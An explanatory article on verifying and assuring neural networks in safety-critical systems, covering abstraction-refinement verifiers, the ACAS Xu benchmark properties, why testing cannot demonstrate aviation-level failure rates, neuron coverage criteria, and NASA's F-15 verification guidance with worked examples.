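# Verifying neural networks by abstraction and refinement, and assuring them in safety-critical systems

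## Neural networks in safety-critical systems and what it means to verify one

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers have built neural networks to steer cars and to warn aircraft of collisions, where one wrong output can kill. Exact proofs about large networks take a great deal of computation, so many verifiers work on an abstraction, which is a simpler model whose possible outputs include all those of the original network. A proof that the abstraction meets the requirement also holds for the network. If the proof fails, the verifier makes the abstraction more exact and tries again.

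### High assurance, verification and validation

A high-assurance system is one whose failure could kill or cause great loss, so its developer must give strong evidence of safety before it is used. The guidebook *Engineering for System Assurance* defines high assurance by that evidence. Someone must have provided compelling evidence that the element satisfies certain critical properties and that no software defect interferes with them.

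In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) advisory circular for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The regulation it explains requires that such a condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised that regulation and brought it closer to its European counterpart. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the whole operational life of all airplanes of the type. Where an applicant calculates a probability, the target is on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour.

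The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough estimates that the British aviation authority made in the 1960s, when it was preparing to certify Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA does not accept the number alone as proof of compliance, and applies it only to hazards that can be controlled statistically.

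That restriction matters for neural networks because the FAA separates a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A network that gives a wrong output for some input will, in exact arithmetic, give the same wrong output whenever that input recurs, even though nothing has worn out or broken. In the FAA's terms this looks like a development error, which applicants address more through disciplined development and checking than through failure rates. The figure of 10⁻⁹ still shows how much confidence is needed, but no ordinary test campaign is large enough to establish such a low failure rate statistically.

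Verification and validation both contribute to that confidence. In NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, engineers verify a product against its specifications to ensure that "the product was built right", and validate it against the expectations of the people it serves to ensure that "the right product was built". For a network, verification usually means a mathematical proof that a written requirement holds, while validation checks whether that requirement was the right one. A proof can be correct even though the requirement is wrong, and this nearly happened in the field's best-known case study.

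### What a network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made of units called neurons. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, write the values of layer i as a vector Vᵢ, so that V₁ is the input and Vₙ the output. Each hidden layer, meaning each layer between those two, follows the rule

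Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector Bᵢ holds the biases, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) acts on each neuron separately. So a neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds its bias, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. The output layer omits the last step: Vₙ = WₙVₙ₋₁ + Bₙ.

The smallest example network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with all biases zero. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are 1 and 2. For the input 3, the hidden neurons receive 3 and −3, ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and the output is 1·3 + 2·0 = 3. For the input −3, they receive −3 and 3, ReLU turns these into 0 and 3, and the output is 1·0 + 2·3 = 6. The graph of the output against the input is two straight lines that meet at zero, with a different hidden neuron active on each.

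A larger ReLU network also reduces to a linear formula plus a constant once we fix which neurons are on and which are off. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many can never occur. A verifier has to consider both cases only for an unstable neuron, one whose input can take either sign within the set of network inputs under study.

This is also why nobody can review a network the way they would review a program. A programmer who wants a warning whenever another aircraft comes within a certain distance writes a line that compares the distance with a limit, and a reviewer can find that line and match it to the requirement. In a network, no weight stands for the limit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data, without direct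 human guidance on how to do the computation. A reviewer can inspect every parameter, and the function is fully determined, but the reviewer can only get from the parameters to a statement about behaviour by calculation. Elboher and colleagues point out that code reviews and coding guidelines do not yet have a successful counterpart for networks.

### The verification query

A property is a statement that a network maps every input in a given set to an output in a given set. Verifiers usually search for a violation of the property. A query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. Q is the negation of the wanted output condition, so it describes the forbidden outputs. The verifier looks for an input x₀ for which both P(x₀) and Q(N(x₀)) hold. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property is proved. If one exists,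 the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x₀ is a counterexample.

The reversal confuses many newcomers, and papers differ in which form they use. Cordeiro and colleagues let Q stand for the wanted outputs and write the problem as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network. The two forms are equivalent once Q is negated. Working tools use the reversed form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the field's annual contest, interprets each specification as a definition of counterexamples.

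The two answers require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and on its own it gives the user nothing to run. A verifier must therefore be sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. Soundness is not enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. The second requirement is completeness, meaning that the verifier proves every true property and refutes every false one if given enough time. Exact verification is computationally hard, so even a complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

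Robustness properties require hardly any knowledge of the application. A robustness property states that changing an input by no more than a given distance does not alter the network's decision. For an input x₀ and a distance δ, P is the condition ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, which lets each coordinate of the input change by at most δ, and Q is the condition that the network makes a different decision. Cordeiro and colleagues give a variant that instead bounds how far the output values move. They argue that a network cannot learn either property from data alone, because both concern inputs outside the training data. Robustness does not guarantee correctness, because a network that gives the same wrong answer for every input within δ of x₀ is still robust there.

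### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replacement used 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried out their verifier on these networks in *Reluplex*, and the networks have served as a benchmark ever since, including in the 2025 competition.

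Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder measured from the own aircraft's heading, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the *lowest* score marks the best advisory. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

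Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for neural networks, because a network's inputs vary continuously and it could still fail between the simulated points. They wrote down ten properties and searched for violations of each.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
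| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| φ2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 | proved |
| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away at a lower speed: same requirement | 42 | proved |
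| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | refuted |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved |

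Property φ3 shows what lies behind such a row. In words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network does not advise clear of conflict. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input condition P is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and the forbidden output Q is

y_COC ≤ yⱼ for each of the other four advisories j,

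where y_COC is the score for clear of conflict. The query was unsatisfiable on all 42 networks, after just under eight hours of computation in total. The three networks left out are those for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, where the same advisory may well be right.

At the speeds in P, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the whole distance in less than a second. The proof is exact and covers every point of the region, but the region includes only a small part of the encounters that matter, and a turn of three degrees per second can do little in it. Validation has to determine whether proofs for ten such regions are enough to show that the adviser is safe.

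A verifier can find a violation, but someone who knows the system's purpose must decide whether the network or the requirement is at fault. Property φ2 failed on 35 networks, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later considered acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. In that case, the fault lay in the requirement. For φ8, the counterexample showed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

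The team also tested one network's robustness at five arbitrary input points. At the first point, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory, but no change of up to 0.025 could. At the fifth, no change of up to 0.1 could alter it, and proving this took about four hours. Because robustness varies from point to point within a single network, a proof at one point does not show that the network is robust at another.

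### Abstraction and refinement

The method of proving things about a simpler stand-in grew up in model checking, the automatic examination of every state that a program or hardware design can reach. The number of states soon becomes unmanageable. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, merged groups of states into single abstract states, keeping every transition that any member of a group could make. The merged system can do everything the original can, and usually more. Their loop, put in general terms, has four steps:

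1. Build an abstraction that over-approximates the original.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it holds for the original, and the work is done.
3. If the check yields a counterexample, test it on the original. If it is a violation there too, the property is false.
4. If the original does not violate the property in this way, the counterexample is spurious. Refine the abstraction and return to step 2.

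For example, suppose a traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to verify is that it always returns to red. An abstraction might merge green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, the abstraction has a step from "go" to itself, so it allows the light to stay on "go" for ever. The real light cannot do this, so the counterexample is spurious, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

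This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, because the spurious counterexample determines what to refine. Clarke and colleagues trace this use of counterexamples to Kurshan's "localization reduction", which either kept a variable exact or left it free. Their own version allowed many levels of abstraction in between. They proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and they used a fast heuristic instead. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which their model checker could not handle on its own, CEGAR found a subtle error after three refinements.

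The loop is sound, meaning that a verdict of "proved" can be trusted, as long as the abstraction includes every behaviour of the original, even if the refinements are poorly chosen. Completeness depends on step 4, because the refinements must eventually make the abstraction exact enough to settle the question. For neural networks, step 3 is quick, since testing a counterexample takes one evaluation of the network. Step 1 requires new methods. For a network with a single output, for instance, it is enough to find a smaller network whose output is never below that of the original. If the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original.

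A network with two hidden neurons is large enough to show the methods at work:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The property is N(x) ≤ 0.6. As a query, P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q is N(x) > 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. Its maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds by a margin of 0.1. An abstraction proves the property without refinement if it overstates the maximum by at most 0.1. Otherwise, it returns a spurious counterexample and has to be refined.

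## Why testing alone cannot establish the required reliability

A tester could run the two-neuron network on a thousand inputs between −1 and 1 and never see an output above 0.6, but every other input would remain unchecked. Statistics can partly make up for this, because a long enough run without failure makes a high failure rate unlikely. But demonstrating the low failure rates that aviation requires would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing without a failure.

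### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently from one hour to the next. It then has a probability of e^(−λn) of running for n hours without failing. A tester who sees no failure in n hours can claim a rate below λ at confidence 1 − α if a system with rate λ would pass the same test with a probability of at most α. That requires e^(−λn) ≤ α, or

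n ≥ ln(1/α)/λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour and 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 100, or about 4.6. The test therefore needs 4.6 billion hours, which is about 525,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule for software in general, and put the multiplier at 3 instead of 4.6 for 95% confidence. Modest targets are within reach, especially when many copies run at once:

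| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours at 99% confidence | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, the testing required for 10⁻⁹ rises to 6.6 billion hours. If the developer repairs the fault, the hours before the repair were spent testing a different system.

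Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the strictness of the target with a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If one system on each aircraft fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one such failure in the fleet is about a tenth, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

### Three attempts to shorten the test

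*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) makes the classic case against testing as proof of extreme reliability. Its target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets this target runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. But one failure is weak evidence about the failure rate. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system at 5% and the risk of accepting one that is ten times worse at about 1%, the tester has to wait for the third failure, an expected wait of 342 years.

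Reliability growth models are meant to predict reliability from a shorter test. Engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the extrapolated curve reached the target failure rate at the 23rd bug, which alone would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other five, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

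Redundancy can make a system much more reliable than its individual parts if the parts fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system goes with the majority. With independent failures, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same explanation applies to networks trained on the same examples. A test of feasible length cannot establish independence either. If single versions fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and pairs fail together at 10⁻⁷, where independence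 would give 10⁻¹⁰, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

### What prior evidence can add

The formula for n ignores everything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference lets the assessor start from a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a number of failures and a number of hours already observed. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

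((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

If an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another t₀ failure-free hours is therefore one half, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

A more confident prior shortens the test, but only because an assessor who uses it already assumes most of what the test is meant to show. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to give a system even odds of surviving a million hours after a thousand-hour test. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Under that prior, the system's chance of surviving a million hours is already 45.8% before testing, and the test adds about four percentage points.

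Such a prior needs evidence. One source is a good record for the development method, but if a method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the eleventh succeeds is only 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini accept mathematical proof as another source, with the reservations that a proof may contain an error and that the formal description it applies to may not match the real product and its surroundings.

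Few assessors can honestly state a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for much less: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and a floor below which no rate can plausibly lie. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then finds the least favourable prior that fits those statements. When the test shows no failures, their result reduces to

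n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(p − ε),

where p is the failure rate to be shown and c the confidence wanted. They applied it to self-driving cars, with the death rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per hundred million miles, as p. The usual statistics require 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

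The same formula shows how little testing contributes at 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the true rate is no more than 10⁻¹¹, reaching 99% confidence that it is no more than 10⁻⁹ still takes 2.4 billion failure-free hours. A large test campaign of a million failure-free hours multiplies the odds in the system's favour by only about 1.001. Nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence about the design, and Zhao and colleagues list formal verification of neural networks as one possible source. It is harder to say how much confidence a proof deserves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

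Updating a system weakens the evidence from earlier testing, and this problem is worse for neural networks because developers keep retraining them. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and then receives an update. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, they require another 170 million, more than the first version needed.

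### Why code coverage transfers badly

Developers of ordinary critical software also measure coverage, which is how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. Coverage gives no failure rate, but it reveals code that no test has reached. The most critical aircraft software requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression in the code, and its conditions are the simplest true-or-false expressions within it. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can by itself change the decision's outcome.

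Suppose a program warns the pilot if another aircraft is "near AND (approaching OR climbing)". The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition matters. An aircraft that is near and approaching, but not climbing, triggers the warning. Removing either "near" or "approaching" stops it, so both matter. An aircraft that is near and climbing, but not approaching, triggers it again, so "climbing" matters too. Programmers write decisions to carry out requirements, so a decision that the tests don't cover points to a missing test or to code that nobody can justify.

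The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply and add. Its few decisions include the comparison with zero in each ReLU and the choice of the best score. A handful of inputs covers all these decisions, and would do so even if the weights were random. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) noted early on, in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, that code verification concerns the network's software and not its training.

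Researchers responded by measuring coverage of the neurons instead. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A faulty variant of the two-neuron network shows how little this can mean:

M(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The single test x = 1 makes both neurons positive, so neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is 100%. The output is 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.6, but M exceeds the limit for every x between 0.6 and 0.8, a tenth of the input range.

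Later criteria are finer. k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Surprise coverage compares the neurons' response to a test input with their responses to the training data. Sun, Huang and colleagues modelled four criteria on MC/DC in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists criteria dated as late as 2024.

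Most of the evidence on whether higher coverage finds more faults is discouraging. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a preliminary experiment in which adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. A test suite can therefore reach new parts of this space without getting closer to the errors.

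Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea more directly. They took existing algorithms that generate adversarial examples and added a term that rewards neuron coverage. Higher coverage made the resulting test suites reveal fewer defects, contain less natural-looking inputs, and produce errors that favoured particular classes more strongly.

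NLC, a newer coverage criterion, measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary, and it outperformed its rivals in its developers' experiments. But *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's developers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

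*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models and four tasks. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so coverage mostly reflected novelty. It was a better measure of variety. Coverage tracked how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how many categories they came from in 30. It is therefore a reasonable check on whether a test suite is too uniform, but high coverage gives little reason to trust a network.

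### What a held-out test set shows

Developers usually judge a network on a held-out test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. If the network gets all 10,000 examples in such a set right, the formula for n, with examples in place of hours, gives an error rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ per input at 99% confidence. A controller that handles ten inputs a second could still make about 17 errors an hour. To meet a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, its error rate per input would have to be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 17 billion times lower than the bound from the test.

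The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most systems can survive a single wrong output. But successive inputs resemble each other, so an error on one camera image may well persist on the next, and a developer who relies on errors being brief also needs evidence that they are. Larger samples still cannot establish the required reliability. Even if all 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier certification work on collision avoidance had been independent and free of failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about three per million encounters.

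A larger test set does little to establish reliability against adversarial inputs. Testing estimates how often the network errs on inputs that occur naturally, but an attacker chooses the input. A network can classify all 10,000 test examples correctly even though a tiny change to any one of them would make it fail.

### Statistical guarantees and their assumptions

The failure-rate formula assumes that tests follow the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Operating records rarely include that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new installation, the software will occasionally fail there, however long it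 has run without failure elsewhere. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Estimating reliability from tests also requires the tester to detect every failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how demanding this is for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Records that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can also lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate the system's reliability, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.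 The monitor's decisions may also depend on each other, because it makes them in quick succession. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that when tests may be dependent, an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as successes accumulate.

Simulation greatly reduces the time that testing takes. At ten inputs a second, 4.6 billion hours is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ inputs, and a computer that evaluated a small network 100 million times a second would finish in about 19 days. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had eased the problem in this way. But we may then doubt whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks each output judges it correctly.

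Importance sampling reduces the number of runs further. The tester draws situations from a distribution q in which dangerous ones are common, and corrects the estimate by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution in service. If q makes a kind of near-collision a thousand times as frequent as it is in service, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if the tester knows p, including its rare extremes, and if q covers every situation in which the system can fail. A kind of failure that nobody thought of may never appear in the sample, and the estimate then omits it without warning.

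Developers know the exact distribution when they generate the randomness themselves. Randomized smoothing uses this to guarantee robustness to adversarial changes. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the guaranteed distance is about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and covers only changes to the particular input tested.

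Conformal prediction needs no knowledge of the distribution. The developer runs the network on n fresh examples with known answers and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the truth with probability 1 − δ, the method uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as a margin around each new prediction. With 99 examples and δ = 0.01, that is the largest error. The method assumes that the examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. A change in operating conditions breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so it can hold even if the network's errors exceed the margin on every input of some rare kind. Reaching a δ of 10⁻⁹ also takes about a billion examples.

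Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, an entrant in the 2025 competition, has a mode based on conformal prediction that copes better with large networks and inputs than its exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The difference between probabilistic and exact guarantees matters when violations are confined to a small region. Suppose a network takes inputs from −1 to 1 and breaks its limit only on an interval two millionths wide. A test of 10,000 uniformly random samples will miss that interval about 99 times out of 100, whereas a complete verifier, given enough time, will find a counterexample there.

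## The verification and validation guidance of Taylor (2006) and Schumann and Liu (2010)

Much of the early guidance on assuring neural networks came from a NASA programme that put them into the flight controls of a piloted F-15. One of those networks kept learning during flight, so engineers had to decide whether to let it fly before its final weights existed. Two edited collections, neither of them a standard, gather methods from this programme and from other fields: *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2006) and *Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems* (Schumann and Liu, 2010).

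### The flight-control programme

McDonnell Aircraft developed the original idea under a NASA contract. Urnes, Hoy and colleagues explained in *A Neural Based Intelligent Flight Control System for the NASA F-15* that the system would identify the aircraft's stability and control properties in flight. It would then use them to recompute its feedback gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to an error. Ordinary flight controls rely on assumptions about how the aircraft responds, and a broken control surface makes those assumptions false. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) gives the aim as helping a pilot land safely after a major failure or combat damage.

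The first version to fly used two networks. One was trained beforehand and then fixed, and it supplied baseline estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The other adjusted to changes during flight. In a 2002 report for NASA, Mackall and colleagues considered fixed networks easier to verify because engineers can compute their expected outputs in advance. They left most questions about in-flight learning to further research.

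NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, in West Virginia, to do some of that research and write a guide. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, described several experimental approaches, none of them dominant. They thought training a network and testing it on similar data was adequate in most cases, but not for safety-critical systems.

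### Guidance for each stage of development

Taylor's book (2006) presented the first results of the contract. It introduced promising methods, from hazard analysis to visualization, when no standard for verifying neural networks existed. A year later, Pullum, Taylor and Darrah (2007) published the step-by-step guide, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*. It supplements IEEE 1012-1998, the general standard for software verification and validation. Engineers still carry out the tasks in the standard, with added advice for neural networks.

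Pullum and colleagues arrange their guidance under six processes: management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance. Many of the additions go back to the 2002 report. Under the same headings, the main recommendations of Mackall and colleagues are:

| Process | What a network adds |
|---|---|
| Management | Include network specialists and people who have tested safety-critical systems |
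| Acquisition and supply | Check that the supplier can meet the requirements, and agree on acceptance criteria |
| Development: requirements | Specify the type of network, learning algorithm, training data, output ranges and acceptable errors |
| Development: design | Train until the error is small with as few weights as possible, fix the weights, and test on independent data |
| Development: integration and testing | Check data formats, worst-case timing and responses to failures, and have pilots evaluate the system |
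| Operation | Compare the outputs that the aircraft transmits in flight with the expected ones |
| Maintenance | When reusing a trained network, check that loading it has not altered the weights |

Pullum and colleagues also extend configuration management, which normally tracks versions of code and documents, to a network's training and design. This matters because retraining can change what a network does without changing its code.

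A developer can easily follow such a list and still miss a fault. For example, Mackall and colleagues warn that a low mean squared error does not show that training was adequate over the whole range of use. A network that is exactly right at 999 points and wrong by 3 at one other has a mean squared error of only 0.009. They therefore also ask for the maximum error.

### Rule extraction

Rule extraction converts a trained network into if-then rules that a reviewer can compare with the requirements. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application*, devised a version for the F-15's adaptive network. In this kind of network, called a dynamic cell structure, each neuron marks a position among the possible inputs. The network finds the neuron nearest to an input, so the neurons divide the inputs into cells. The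 algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the network and record which neuron is nearest to each training input.
2. Group the training inputs that share a nearest neuron.
3. For each group, find the smallest and largest value of every input variable.
4. Write one rule per neuron. If every input variable lies within its range, the answer is the neuron's category or, for a continuous output, the range of outputs in the group.

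A case with two neurons shows what the rules can miss. Put a neuron with answer A at (0, 0) and a neuron with answer B at (1, 1). The network answers A when x + y is below 1 and B when it is above 1. Suppose the training inputs for A are (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0), and those for B are (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1). The algorithm then produces two rules:

- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.9, the answer is A.
- If 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 1, the answer is B.

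Both rules apply at (0.8, 0.8), where the network outputs B, and neither applies at (0, 0.95), where it outputs A. The rules describe rectangles, but the real border between the cells is a diagonal line. Taylor's book includes a chapter on rule extraction "as a formal method", but rules like these can omit some of the network's behaviour, so they are not the kind of abstraction that supports a proof. Checking them may uncover a fault but cannot show that the network has none.

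Darrah and colleagues first tried the algorithm on measurements of 150 iris flowers. The rules gave the same species as the network for 82% of the flowers. A refined algorithm that follows the geometry of the cells later reached 100% agreement. But as Darrah and colleagues had foreseen, exact descriptions can become as hard to understand as the weights themselves when there are many input variables.

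The team also extracted rules from networks trained on data from an F-15 simulator. One rule covers Mach numbers from 0.739 to 0.774 and puts a coefficient for the aircraft's pitching motion between 0.346 and 0.409. The neighbouring rule covers Mach 0.774 to 0.789 and puts the same coefficient between 0.406 and 0.478. The two output ranges overlap slightly, so they show no sign of a sudden jump, which would violate a requirement for smooth transitions. A reviewer can also check the rules for impossible inputs. For example, if engineers start the neurons at zero, the rules may include Mach 0, which is far outside the controller's operating range.

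### Generated tests and stability proofs

Taylor's book has a chapter on generating test data automatically. For a fixed network trained on wind-tunnel measurements, Mackall and colleagues recommend testing between the measured points to look for unexpected jumps. For example, the output of the faulty two-neuron network M should stay below 0.6. It is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.4 at x = 1, but a generated test between them, at x = 0.75, gives 0.65 and reveals the fault.

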